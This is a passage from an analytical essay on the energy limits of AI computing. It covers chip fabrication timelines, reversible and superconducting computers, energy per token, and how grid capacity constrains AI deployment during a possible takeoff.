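A 207-fold improvement is 7.7 doublings. At 2.7 years each, they would take about 21 years from the H100, until around 2043. If the factor were 50, they would take 15 years, and if it were 1,000, they would take 27. At the 40% a year cited in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 207-fold improvement would take 16 years.

Now suppose AI makes chip research ten times faster. If research set the whole pace, 21 years would shrink to about two. But most of the improvement depends on smaller transistors, lower voltages and better insulation, and a company has to build or refit factories to produce them. If each new generation of factories takes three years, and each has to wait for the one before, the total depends mainly on how many generations it takes:

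| Generations of factories | Improvement needed from each | Research | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 207 times | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
| 3 | 5.9 times | 2 years | 9 years | 11 years |
| 6 | 2.4 times | 2 years | 18 years | 20 years |

With six generations, the tenfold speed-up in research saves almost no time. IBM's projected gain of 1.7 times is smaller than any of the improvements in the table, and it would take ten steps of that size to reach 207. To finish in five years, AI would have to work out the final manufacturing process almost entirely by calculation and skip the generations in between. Companies could shorten the other schedules by starting each factory before finishing the previous one, but they would then be building without knowing what had gone wrong in the earlier factory. Robots that built factories faster would help in every case.

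New chip designs can reach existing factories sooner. OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip took nine months to go from design to tape-out, when the finished design is sent to the factory. Peddie, in *OpenAI’s Jalapeño*, counts about 16 months from the project's start in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. Manufacturing was then the slow part. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of systems in place in 2026 and more in 2027.

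Operators can also save energy on chips they already own by running them at a lower voltage. Going from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would roughly halve the energy used in the wires. But the chips would run more slowly, so an operator would need more of them to do the same work in the same time. In a takeoff that lasted only a year, chips would probably be scarce, so few operators would want to do this.

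## Whether other kinds of computer can go lower

The 207-fold limit on further improvement applies to chips that discard both the information and the energy in every switch, but a computer doesn't have to discard either. Engineers have built small machines that recover some of the energy, and others hope to reduce energy use by cooling the hardware or using thermal noise for part of the computation.

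### Computing without erasing

According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025), Landauer considered a computer that never deletes anything, but gave up on the idea because it would have to record every step, and the record would soon fill its memory. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett found a way to get rid of the record without erasing it. The computer runs the program forwards, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the program backwards. Each backward step removes one entry from the record, until only the input and the copied answer remain.

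A small circuit shows how this works. A Toffoli gate takes in three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits, so it erases nothing. Suppose a computer has to find out whether three bits, a, b and c, are all 1. It has two blank bits for working, s and t, and a third, r, for the result. If a, b and c are in fact all 1, the steps are:

| Step | s | t | r |
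|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip s if a and b are both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip t if s and c are both 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy the answer: flip r if t is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip t again if s and c are both 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flip s again if a and b are both 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The same five steps return s and t to 0 for any input. An ordinary circuit would need only the two forward steps, but it would then overwrite s and t and lose the values they held.

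Running everything backwards roughly doubles the computing time. Memory is a bigger problem, because the record grows with every step, and a program of a trillion steps could need room for a trillion extra bits. In 1989 Bennett showed how to use less memory by taking more time. The computer divides the program into segments and saves its state at a few checkpoints. To get two segments ahead, it runs the first, runs the second, and then undoes the first to free the memory its checkpoint used. That takes three runs instead of two. By applying the same trick to larger and larger blocks, the computer can finish 1,024 segments with 11 checkpoints, but it needs about 59,000 runs, 58 times as many as an ordinary computer. More checkpoints would reduce the extra time.

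A program can be partly reversible. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) describes semi-reversible computing, a compromise by Demaine, Lynch, Mirano and Tyagi that permits some erasures and counts the energy they need. A programmer could erase a few bits wherever undoing the steps that produced them would take too long.

### Wolpert's doubts

The physicist David Wolpert doesn't think reversible operations get around the Landauer limit if the computer will be used again. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he argued that returning the machine to its initial state means erasing the old input and everything the machine stored along the way. He thought this would cancel any energy savings, and said that physicists in his field regard reversible computing as a non-starter.

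Bennett's scheme deals with the stored history. *The thermodynamic meaning of negative entropy* (2010) concludes that when the input determines the working bits, there must be a way to clear them without using energy, such as running the program backwards.

Wolpert is right about the input if no other copy of it exists, but an AI model's input is tiny compared with its computation. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains at most about 17,000 bits if the model has a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token performs about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to read the prompt, which is more than ten billion per bit of input. Erasing the prompt at the Landauer limit would release about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, while an H100 at its full 16-bit efficiency would use about 140 joules to read it.

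Wolpert also pointed out that erasure can itself be thermodynamically reversible, as it is with Sagawa's slow piston. Reversible programs are still useful, because an eraser avoids waste only if it is matched to the bits it erases. *Overview of Information Theory, Computer Science Theory, and Stochastic Thermodynamics* (2019) explains that a process that erases one mixture of 0s and 1s without waste will waste energy on any other. For example, an eraser designed for evenly mixed bits wastes about half of kT ln 2 on each bit that has a 90% chance of being 0. In a real program, those chances differ from bit to bit and depend on one another, but running the program backwards works without anyone having to know them.

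### Getting the charge back

Avoiding erasure would save almost nothing on an ordinary chip, which wastes far more than kT ln 2 each time it charges a wire from a fixed voltage. If the voltage rises gradually instead, the current is smaller and the wire heats up less. For a steady rise that lasts much longer than the circuit's natural charging time,

energy lost = (RC ÷ τ) × CV²

where R is the circuit's resistance, C its capacitance, V the final voltage and τ the time the voltage takes to rise. (The current is CV/τ, and it produces heat at a rate of R times the current squared.) An ordinary switch loses ½CV², so a rise lasting 20 times RC loses only a tenth as much. The power supply then lowers the voltage just as gradually and takes the charge back. Engineers call this adiabatic switching.

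The logic has to be reversible as well. To remove the charge gently, the circuit must still have a record of whether the wire is charged. If it has already overwritten its inputs, it has to dump the charge, as an ordinary chip does.

Doubling the time an operation takes halves the energy it loses. Ten chips running at a tenth of the speed could do the same work as one at full speed, for a tenth of the power. Quanta Magazine reports that Hannah Earley, then at the University of Cambridge, calculated the precise relationship between heat and speed in 2022. AI suits this tradeoff because many chips can share its computations. Cooler chips can also sit closer together, which shortens the wires between them. But transistors leak a little current all the time, so below some speed the extra leakage outweighs the savings.

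*Scaling up Reversible Logic with HKI Superconducting Inductors* (DeBenedictis, 2025) estimates that such circuits can recover about 90% of their energy at 1 gigahertz, a typical speed for ordinary chips, and 99% or more at lower speeds. These estimates exclude losses in the power supply.

At today's prices, few buyers would pay much for a reversible chip's energy savings. Five years of electricity for an H100 costs about a tenth as much as the chip. A reversible chip of the same speed that used 90% less electricity would therefore be worth buying only if it cost less than 9% more. Slowing it down tenfold would save at most another 1% of the H100's price, but the buyer would need ten chips instead of one. The case for reversible chips would be stronger if competition brought chip prices close to manufacturing cost. If the hardware and its electricity cost the same, a 90% saving on electricity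 would justify paying up to 90% more for the hardware.

### Frank's case and the chips so far

Michael Frank has worked on reversible computing since the 1990s, first at MIT, then at Sandia National Laboratories and now at Vaire Computing, a London startup that Earley co-founded. He said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) that nobody knows of a fundamental limit on how little energy a fast reversible process could lose, though one may exist. Some programs, such as simulations of reversible physical systems, need no extra memory or steps to run reversibly. For others, designers would have to find the point where the energy saved outweighs the extra work. Frank estimated that reversible computing had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for conventional computing, so slow progress doesn't show that the idea is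 bad. He also thought the transition could take decades even after researchers had solved the fundamental problems.

Reversible chips have faced a technical obstacle as well as a financial one. DeBenedictis counts about a dozen reversible test chips since the early 1990s and knows of no attempt to scale any of them up, which he blames on the power supply. To recycle energy, the supply has to pass charge back and forth, and this usually takes an inductor, a coil that stores energy in a magnetic field. Transistors have shrunk enormously, but inductors need space for their magnetic fields, so they often ended up outside the chip. DeBenedictis proposes flat superconducting inductors, which could be printed in layers on top of the circuit. By his calculation, two layers would power a chip that controls a quantum computer, but a data-centre chip would need a hundred or more, which nobody can yet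 manufacture. The superconducting inductors now available also work only at about 4 kelvin.

Vaire put the power supply on the chip itself. Its test chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation in tests in August 2025, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Frank said it was the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board supply of this kind. In Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing*, the company measures its progress by a recovery factor R, the energy used by the logic divided by the energy lost in each cycle. The share of energy recovered is 1 − 1/R. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives the results for Ice River's two circuits:

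| | Recovery factor | Energy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ice River's adder (measured) | 1.41 | 29% |
| Ice River's array of capacitors (measured) | 1.77 | 44% |
| DeBenedictis's estimate at 1 gigahertz, without the power supply | 10 | 90% |
| A resonator that Vaire plans to build | about 3,300 | 99.97% |

Ice River ran at 500 megahertz and was made with an older, 22-nanometre process. Earley told eeNews Europe (*Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*) that the company had concentrated on the power supply and deliberately kept the logic simple. The adder's gain is still small, since conventional chips improve by a factor of 1.41 in about 16 months at the historical rate.

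The planned resonator is mechanical. Boing Boing's *Breakthrough in reversible computing technology* (2025) quotes Earley as saying that the approach could "in principle" give a 4,000-fold improvement over 10 to 15 years. Frank, posting online as mikepfrank, wrote that the number came from an analysis and that detailed circuit simulations had shown about the same savings. He added that the resonator's quality limits the savings in practice. Speed is another difficulty. If a circuit lost a tenth of its energy at 1 gigahertz and had to make up the rest of the 4,000-fold improvement by slowing down, it would run at 2.5 megahertz. Doing the same work in the same time would then take 400 times as many chips.

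FirstPrinciples reports that Vaire plans to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. DeBenedictis, who doesn't work for the company, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anybody before it, but that it had "a challenge ahead". In November 2026, Vaire still said it believed all computation would be reversible in 15 years, but its news list included no results from a second chip, so a product in 2028 looks optimistic.

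### A colder computer

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer can erase a bit with less heat. At 4.2 kelvin (−269 °C), the boiling point of liquid helium, kT ln 2 is about 4 × 10⁻²³ joules, 71 times less than at room temperature. But something has to keep the computer cold. The second law of thermodynamics sets the least work a refrigerator needs to move heat Q from a cold place at temperature T₁ to a warm one at T₂, a result that goes back to Sadi Carnot:

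least work = Q × (T₂ − T₁) ÷ T₁

The total energy used is the heat plus this work, which comes to Q × T₂/T₁. If the computer erases a bit at its own Landauer limit, Q is kT₁ ln 2. Multiplying by T₂/T₁ gives kT₂ ln 2, exactly the limit for a computer at room temperature. Even a perfect refrigerator therefore uses as much energy as the computer saves by running cold. At 4.2 kelvin, a perfect refrigerator needs 70 joules of work per joule of heat, while the best large helium refrigerators need more than 200.

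*Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (Fridman, Keren and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory bit made from a superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance. The bit is the position of a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current with a thread of magnetic field through its middle. Fridman and colleagues found places in a 55-nanometre-thick niobium film where a vortex could settle in either of two positions a few nanometres apart. They pushed it back and forth with an alternating current and tracked it with a magnetic sensor on the tip of a needle. When the vortex stuck behind the barrier between the two positions and jumped late, its movement lagged behind the force, and they used this lag to calculate the energy lost.

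Fridman and colleagues reported an energy of about five times the Landauer limit at 4.2 kelvin and 150,000 switches a second. That figure comes from a simulation, because the steady back-and-forth push in the experiment doesn't erase a bit. An erasure starts with the vortex in an unknown position and ends with it in a chosen one. They first checked that their simulation reproduced the measurements, then used it to model 1,000 erasures. At high speeds, an erasure took a quarter of the energy of a full cycle, because a full cycle needs two jumps and an erasure needs one jump only half the time, when the vortex starts in the wrong position.

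Some measured cycles used less energy than the Landauer limit. This doesn't violate the limit, because in those cycles the vortex had time to jump between the two positions at random, so it couldn't have stored a bit. Even the bit switched 150,000 times a second could hold its contents for only a fraction of a millisecond, because the pair of positions that gave the fivefold figure let the vortex jump by itself about 7,000 times a second. Another pair would hold a bit for days, but switching it took more energy.

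With a perfect refrigerator, a switch that uses five times the limit at 4.2 kelvin uses five times the room-temperature limit once the energy for cooling is included. With a real refrigerator that needs three times the ideal work, the total is about fifteen times the limit. Fridman and colleagues expect a practical version to switch up to 250 million times a second at about ten times the limit, which would become about thirty times with the same real refrigerator. That is within the 10 to 100 times that Ho and colleagues allow for a reliable switch on an ordinary chip, and it excludes the circuits needed to control and read the bit.

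The device could still be useful, since ordinary chips are far above that range. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) reports a claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips, but notes that refrigeration reduces it considerably. A perfect refrigerator would reduce the advantage to about 14,000-fold, and one of the best real ones to roughly 4,000-fold. Superconducting wires would also avoid some of the losses that dominate in ordinary chips. But researchers are still working on single devices. In November 2026, for example, *A tiny superconducting sandwich could help computers use less energy* (Mullen, 2026) described a new MIT memory device made of superconducting and magnetic layers.

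A computer in deep space could radiate its heat directly into its surroundings, without a refrigerator. At 30 kelvin it would release a tenth as much heat per erasure as at room temperature, but each square metre of its surface would radiate only a ten-thousandth as much, so it would need a thousand times the area to perform erasures at the same rate.

### Letting noise do the computing

An ordinary chip uses far more energy than kT for each bit so that thermal noise can't flip it. A thermodynamic computer uses parts with energies close to kT and lets the noise move them. The parts might be voltages in a circuit, connected so that each pushes others up or down. Left alone, they drift towards low-energy arrangements. If an engineer sets the connections so that the right answer has low energy, the machine reaches it without switching any logic gates.

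Whitelam (2025), in *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent*, simulated such a machine on an ordinary computer and trained it to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small images. The machine had 74 fluctuating parts, connected to one another and to the 784 pixels of each image. Whitelam first trained a small conventional neural network on the task. He then adjusted the machine's 63,143 settings to make noise more likely to carry its parts to values like those in the network. After a fixed time, whichever of ten output parts had the highest value gave the answer. The simulated machine got 92.0% of the test images right, compared with 97.3% for the conventional network.

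Whitelam estimated that the neural network needs about 5 × 10¹² kT to classify one digit, allowing 10⁻¹² joules for each of its 26,432 multiplications and the addition that follows it. His estimate for the thermodynamic machine was about 10⁵ kT, fifty million times less. In the simulation, the machine released about 10⁴ kT of heat while recognizing a digit. Supplying the pixel values could take up to 10⁵ kT if each part needed its own copy. Whitelam counted no energy for the connections, because they are fixed parts of the hardware in existing machines, but he noted that they could also need 10⁵ kT if they had to be powered.

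This comparison overstates the thermodynamic machine's advantage, because the digital estimate comes from real chips, while the other covers only the basic physics and leaves out the electronics that would read the answer. Digital hardware could also improve. At Ho and colleagues' limit for 4-bit arithmetic, the neural network would need about 3 × 10⁹ kT, which would reduce the advantage from a factor of fifty million to under thirty thousand. A very simple digital classifier, with 7,840 multiplications, can get about 92% of these images right, and using it instead would reduce the advantage by another factor of three. Training happened entirely on a digital computer, so even a perfect version of this machine would save energy only when running a model.

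The startup Extropic has designed a chip called Z1 that works on a related principle. It runs its transistors at such low voltages that noise flips the bits at random, and each bit influences up to 16 others. A single random bit can't represent a precise number, so Extropic averages over many readings and groups of bits. Random errors shrink only with the square root of the number of readings, so halving the error takes four times as many readings.

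Extropic's *Z1T* (September 2026) claimed energy savings of "over 100x" compared with GPUs for a family of language models designed for its Z1 chip. Extropic trained models of several sizes and measured how their performance improved with more training, but it estimated their energy use rather than measuring it. The estimate was for a system that would divide the work between Z1 and a reprogrammable digital chip, and Extropic compared it with the energy use of an H100. The company calls the study preliminary. The models have only 4-bit weights and four incoming connections per output, whereas in a standard model every output in a layer depends on every input. Extropic found that they improved with scale similarly to standard models, which is encouraging but doesn't show that they would match a frontier model.

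A hundredfold saving is also hard to achieve when digital hardware does part of the work. If the digital hardware used even 2% of the energy the GPU would have used, the whole system could cut energy use by at most a factor of 50, however efficient Z1 was. Newer GPUs would narrow the gap, since Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic is nearly six times as energy-efficient as the H100's 16-bit arithmetic.

### Months or decades

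In a takeoff lasting months, almost all AI would have to run on chips that factories were already producing or had orders for. Chips like Z1 are the most likely exception, because Extropic has a design and factories can make it with ordinary silicon. Developers would still have to redesign and retrain their models, and the new models would have to work about as well as the old ones. A frontier lab might do this quickly with AI's help, but ordering enough of the chips to matter would take longer.

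Existing factories could also make reversible chips. AI might shorten the design work considerably, as the Frostbite processor from Architect Labs suggests. But a reversible chip depends on how its resonator behaves, which engineers have to test on real silicon, and each round of testing takes months. The chips also save the most energy when they run slowly, which would suit few developers while chips were scarce. They would be more attractive if electricity ran short before chips did. They could plausibly matter in a takeoff lasting several years.

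Superconducting computers would need new factories and refrigeration systems large enough for a data centre. At the current pace, this looks likely to take decades, and faster research alone would not shorten the construction time.

Cannell was therefore probably right that reversible computers won't arrive soon enough to affect the first human-level AI. Over decades, though, other kinds of computer may exceed the efficiency limit for conventional chips. If Earley's 4,000-fold improvement applied to an H100, the chip would perform about 5.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule on 16-bit numbers, 19 times Ho and colleagues' central estimate of that limit.

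## Energy per token and the supply of electricity

Until reversible or superconducting computers are ready, AI will run on chips like the H100 and its successors. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or parts of words, so the electricity they use is a product:

electricity = number of tasks × tokens per task × joules per token

The energy needed for an answer of a given quality has been falling quickly, while people have been giving AI more and longer tasks. Whether a takeoff runs short of power depends on which changes faster.

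### Where the joules go

A language model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill). It then writes the answer one token at a time (decoding), because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chips must fetch the model's weights from memory again, along with the saved results of earlier calculations on the conversation (the stored context).

Suppose a model uses 100 billion 16-bit parameters for each token. At Ho and colleagues' figure of 5 picojoules per bit, fetching them all takes 8 joules, while the arithmetic would take an H100 only 0.14 joules at its full 16-bit efficiency. Operators therefore serve many users together, which is called batching. If a hundred users are waiting for their next token, the chips can fetch the parameters once for all of them, which reduces the fetching energy to 0.08 joules per token.

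The tokens of a prompt share the weights in the same way during prefill, so reading a token takes much less energy than writing one. Reading a long prompt of 100,000 tokens would still take an H100 about 4 watt-hours at full efficiency, unless the system had already stored the results from an earlier request.

Users can't share stored context, because every conversation is different. It also fills the chips' memory, so long answers leave room for fewer users at a time. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured the effect on Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, using one of Nvidia's Blackwell B200 chips:

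| | Ordinary conversation | Reasoning about science problems |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answer | 627 tokens | 7,035 tokens |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Energy per token | 0.15 joules | 0.31 joules |
| Energy per answer | 95 joules | 2,192 joules |

The reasoning answers were 11 times as long but took 23 times as much energy. Energy per token also rises within a single long answer. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) reports that when four models wrote up to 128,000 tokens, the last tokens took two to five times as much energy as the first. By then the chips were working on only 19 to 37% as many answers at once as at the start, but they still drew 78 to 94% of their initial power.

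In tests by Chung and colleagues, bigger batches cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five, but each user waited longer for each token. A company that wanted its AI to think as fast as possible would have to run smaller batches and use more energy per token.

AI chips use only part of a data centre's energy. GPUs typically account for a little over 60% of the energy a server uses, according to *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues). Mytton's *Energy use of AI inference* reports Google's finding that its AI chips used 58% of the energy behind its Gemini assistant. Other processors, memory, spare machines and the building used the rest, so the total was about 1.7 times what the AI chips used. Cooling and power conversion add about 56% to the energy of the computing equipment at an average data centre and 8 or 9% at the best, according to *Position* (2026), a paper that treats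 running AI as turning energy into tokens.

### What a query takes

Published figures for the energy of a query differ mainly in how much of this equipment they include. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft, estimates the energy per query with all of it included, for a large, busy service. The team took Nvidia's published speeds for three open models with more than 200 billion parameters, running on H100s, and calculated the energy per query for 10,000 random combinations of answer length, server power and data-centre overhead.

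For example, a server with eight H100s might draw 7.1 kilowatts, plus 20% for overhead. If it generated 2,300 tokens a second across all its users, each token would take 3.7 joules, and a 300-token answer would take 0.31 watt-hours. The team's results for ordinary queries had the same median, and half of them fell between 0.16 and 0.60 watt-hours.

| | Energy per query | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
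| Google's figure for a typical Gemini text prompt | 0.24 watt-hours | Measured across its systems, including idle machines and overhead |
| Oviedo and colleagues, 300-token answer | 0.31 watt-hours | Calculated for whole servers and overhead |
| Oviedo and colleagues, 5,000-token answer | 3.91 watt-hours | The same |
| Chung and colleagues, conversation | 0.05 watt-hours | Measured on B200 GPUs alone, average of many models |
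| Chung and colleagues, reasoning | 1.3 watt-hours | The same |

Sam Altman's figure for an average ChatGPT query, 0.34 watt-hours, is close to the Microsoft estimate, but he didn't say what it included. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimates 0.3 watt-hours and calls this relatively pessimistic. Chung and colleagues' numbers are lower because they counted only GPU energy, used newer chips and included some small models.

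Many of the higher estimates of energy per query come from tests that served one user at a time. One such test of Llama 3.1 70B gave about 1 watt-hour per query after adjustment to 8-bit precision, whereas Oviedo and colleagues calculated 0.09 watt-hours for a busy server. They concluded that estimates from single-user tests are 4 to 20 times too high.

The Microsoft team's figure for long answers is probably too low. It is 2.8 joules per token, less than for short answers, even though measured energy per token rises as answers get longer. The team had speed data only for answers of up to 4,000 tokens and assumed that the speed stayed constant after that, which they acknowledge probably understates the energy. A long answer therefore probably takes more than thirteen times as much energy as a short one.

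### Cheaper answers and longer tasks

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Epoch AI measured this on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Prices also fall when sellers accept smaller profits or chips get cheaper, so they don't track energy use exactly. But chip prices have fallen far less than thirteenfold a year, so most of the drop probably comes from using less computing, and therefore less energy, for the same result.

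Some of the savings come from newer chips and lower-precision weights. At matched speeds, language models used less energy on the B200 than on the H100 in 63 of Chung and colleagues' 72 comparisons. The median saving was 35%, or 1.5 times as many tokens per joule, which matches the improvement in rated 16-bit efficiency. In Yang and Armour's tests, storing weights as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit saved about a quarter of the energy, with almost no change in scores. But Chung and colleagues found that 8-bit models used more energy in small batches of 8 to 16, because converting the numbers added work and left the chips underused.

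Energy use depends heavily on the choice of model. Yang and Armour ran 86 versions of open models through seven benchmarks. IBM's Granite 4.2 30B, set to reason before answering, scored 77.6. Google's Gemma 4 26B scored 79.5 without reasoning and used 1/27 as much energy. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that improvements already in use or close to it could together cut the energy per query by a factor of 8 to 20. In their optimistic case, better hardware contributes a factor of 2, better server management 2.5, and better models 4.

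Longer tasks offset much of this. When Yang and Armour switched on reasoning in models that allow a choice, energy use rose 3.7 times on average. Scores rose by a median of 4.5 points out of 100, but they fell in eight of the 44 comparisons, partly because the tests cut off answers that ran too long. Allowing longer answers improved some models' scores with far less energy than others. For the last doubling of the length limit, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning used 1 watt-hour for each extra point on a mathematics contest, while GLM-5.3-Flash used 239 watt-hours.

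Agents, which plan and carry out a task over many steps, use even more. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 uses 100,000 to a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At 3 joules per token, that is 83 to 830 watt-hours, about as much energy as 270 to 2,700 ordinary chat queries.

The number of tasks is growing as well. *Position* cites reports that AI services in China were handling about 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, roughly a thousand times as many as in early 2024. That is about a thirtyfold increase each year, more than twice the factor by which the price of a given level of performance falls each year. Cheaper tokens encourage people to use more of them, so an efficiency gain can increase AI's total electricity use. The mix of queries also has a large effect. Oviedo and colleagues calculated that a billion ordinary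 queries a day would use about 0.73 gigawatt-hours a day, an average of 30 megawatts. If one query in ten needed a long answer, the total would rise to 1.7 gigawatt-hours.

### A token at the Landauer limit

A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. With ten bit erasures for each operation, Forethought's very low count for 8-bit arithmetic, the Landauer limit at room temperature is

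2 × 10¹¹ × 10 × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁹ joules per token

The Microsoft estimate implies about 3 joules per token for a large model on H100s, with cooling included. The B200 tests suggest a somewhat lower figure. Qwen 3 32B used 0.31 joules per token when reasoning, so a similar model with 100 billion parameters might use about 1 joule, or 1.7 with the rest of the data centre. Taking 3 joules as a cautious round number, the comparison is:

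| | Joules per token | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit, ten erasures per operation | 0.000000006 | 1 |
| Conventional chip at Ho and colleagues' central limit, 16-bit | 0.0007 | 120,000 |
| H100 at its full rated efficiency, 16-bit | 0.14 | 25 million |
| Large model in a working data centre | 3 | 500 million |

The gap is between eight and nine orders of magnitude, about two more than Forethought's estimate for chips alone. Part of the difference comes from precision, because Forethought's figure for today's chips is several times higher than the H100's rated efficiency at 16 bits. Most of the rest arises because a data centre achieves only about a twentieth of the H100's rated efficiency. Other equipment and cooling account for a factor of 1.7 of this loss, and the remaining factor of 12 comes from fetching weights and stored context, exchanging results between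 chips and waiting for work. The B200 running Qwen 3 32B on reasoning problems reached at most a tenth of its rated 16-bit efficiency. Engineers can recover some of this loss on existing chips by changing the software or the model.

Better algorithms lower both this limit and the energy that chips use, because both depend on the number of operations. No law of physics requires 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token. Erasing the about 17 bits that a token can carry would release only about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, a hundred billion times less than the limit for the calculation that produced the token.

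### Waiting for the grid

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. Much of this went to computing unrelated to AI. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that data centres' demand grew by 17% that year, while total electricity demand grew by 3%.

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about 3% of the world's demand. In November 2026, the agency raised this to 1,000 terawatt-hours in *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), which assumes that governments keep to their stated policies. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) gives the same figure and attributes about three quarters of the increase to AI facilities. At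 that level, data centres would draw an average of 114 gigawatts, and their electricity use would have doubled in five years, growing by about 16% a year.

This pace has little to do with a shortage of fuel or sunlight. A large data centre needs power at a particular place and nearly all the time, which may require new transmission lines, substations and power stations. New power stations take years to plan, approve and build, as do many on-site generators. According to Asianet Newsable, the IEA expects grid connection delays and shortages of electrical equipment, memory and chip packaging to slow growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support.

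Britain has a similar queue. Its 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Developers won't build all of them, but the grid operator still has to work out which requests to plan for.

Equipment inside the data centre is also in demand. The trade publication Enlit reports that AI servers packed eleven times as much power into the same space in 2025 as in 2020, and that the IEA expects a further fourfold increase by 2027. Such servers need more transformers and power electronics, some of which depend on materials from a few producers, notably in China.

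Whether a particular site runs out of power or chips first is a matter of arithmetic. *Position* gives a formula for it, which in simplified form is

tokens per second = the smaller of (FLOP per second ÷ FLOP per token) and (watts ÷ joules per token)

A gigawatt could supply about half a million Blackwell chips, at 1,200 watts each multiplied by 1.7 to cover everything else on the site. An owner with a million chips would have to leave half of them switched off, while one with 250,000 would use only half the power. *Energy per token*, a reference page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes power as often a tighter constraint on new sites than money. When power is the constraint, lowering the energy per token has the same effect as a larger grid connection. Halving it lets a site produce twice as many tokens with the same power, provided that it has enough chips.

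### AI workers per gigawatt

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much work AI could do running on a gigawatt of electricity. An AI worker here means enough AI to do as many tasks each day as one person does in a working day, counting only tasks that AI can already do.

Epoch AI estimated the tokens in a working day in two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to around 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Alternatively, GPT-5's 100,000 to a million tokens for an hour of software work become 800,000 to 8 million for a day. At 3 joules per token, a gigawatt produces about 29 trillion tokens a day. The table also shows the result if tokens take a third as much energy or about three times as much:

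| Joules per token | 240,000 tokens per working day | 800,000 tokens | 8 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 million workers | 108 million | 11 million |
| 3 | 120 million workers | 36 million | 3.6 million |
| 10 | 36 million workers | 11 million | 1.1 million |

The number of tokens per worker is the weakest assumption. Harder work may need more planning, checking and repeated attempts than the software tasks that Epoch AI used. At 80 million tokens a day per worker, ten times the top of Epoch AI's range, a gigawatt would still run 360,000 workers at 3 joules per token. Many of an agent's tokens also take less computation, because the agent rereads the same documents. SemiAnalysis lists an agent benchmark in which more than 95% of the context the chips need is already stored.

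A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a gigawatt would power 50 million of them, which is within the range for AI workers. At 3 joules per token, an AI worker averages 8 watts at 240,000 tokens a day, 28 watts at 800,000 and 280 watts at 8 million. Cannell allowed a kilowatt for each AI when he calculated how many the world's energy could support, so his estimate was, if anything, too low.

The reason is that the model does less computing than a brain, not that chips have become as efficient as neurons. A brain performing the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would do about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in an eight-hour day, while a model that uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token would do between 5 × 10¹⁶ and 1.6 × 10¹⁸. Estimates of how many digital workers a given amount of computing could support therefore depend heavily on whether they count tokens or use the brain's FLOP. By counting tokens, Epoch AI estimated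 that OpenAI had enough computing in 2025 for about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. Dividing the same computing by the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second gives only about 100,000. Counting tokens is the better guide for tasks that AI can do, since it starts from the computing that real models use. Nobody knows how many tokens AI will need for tasks it can't yet do.

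The comparison with the brain also leaves out training. If GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 chips ran for a hundred days at full power, they and their surrounding equipment would have used about 0.5 terawatt-hours. Divided among ten million AI workers, that is about 50 kilowatt-hours each, compared with about 3,500 for a human brain in its first twenty years.

### Power early and late in a takeoff

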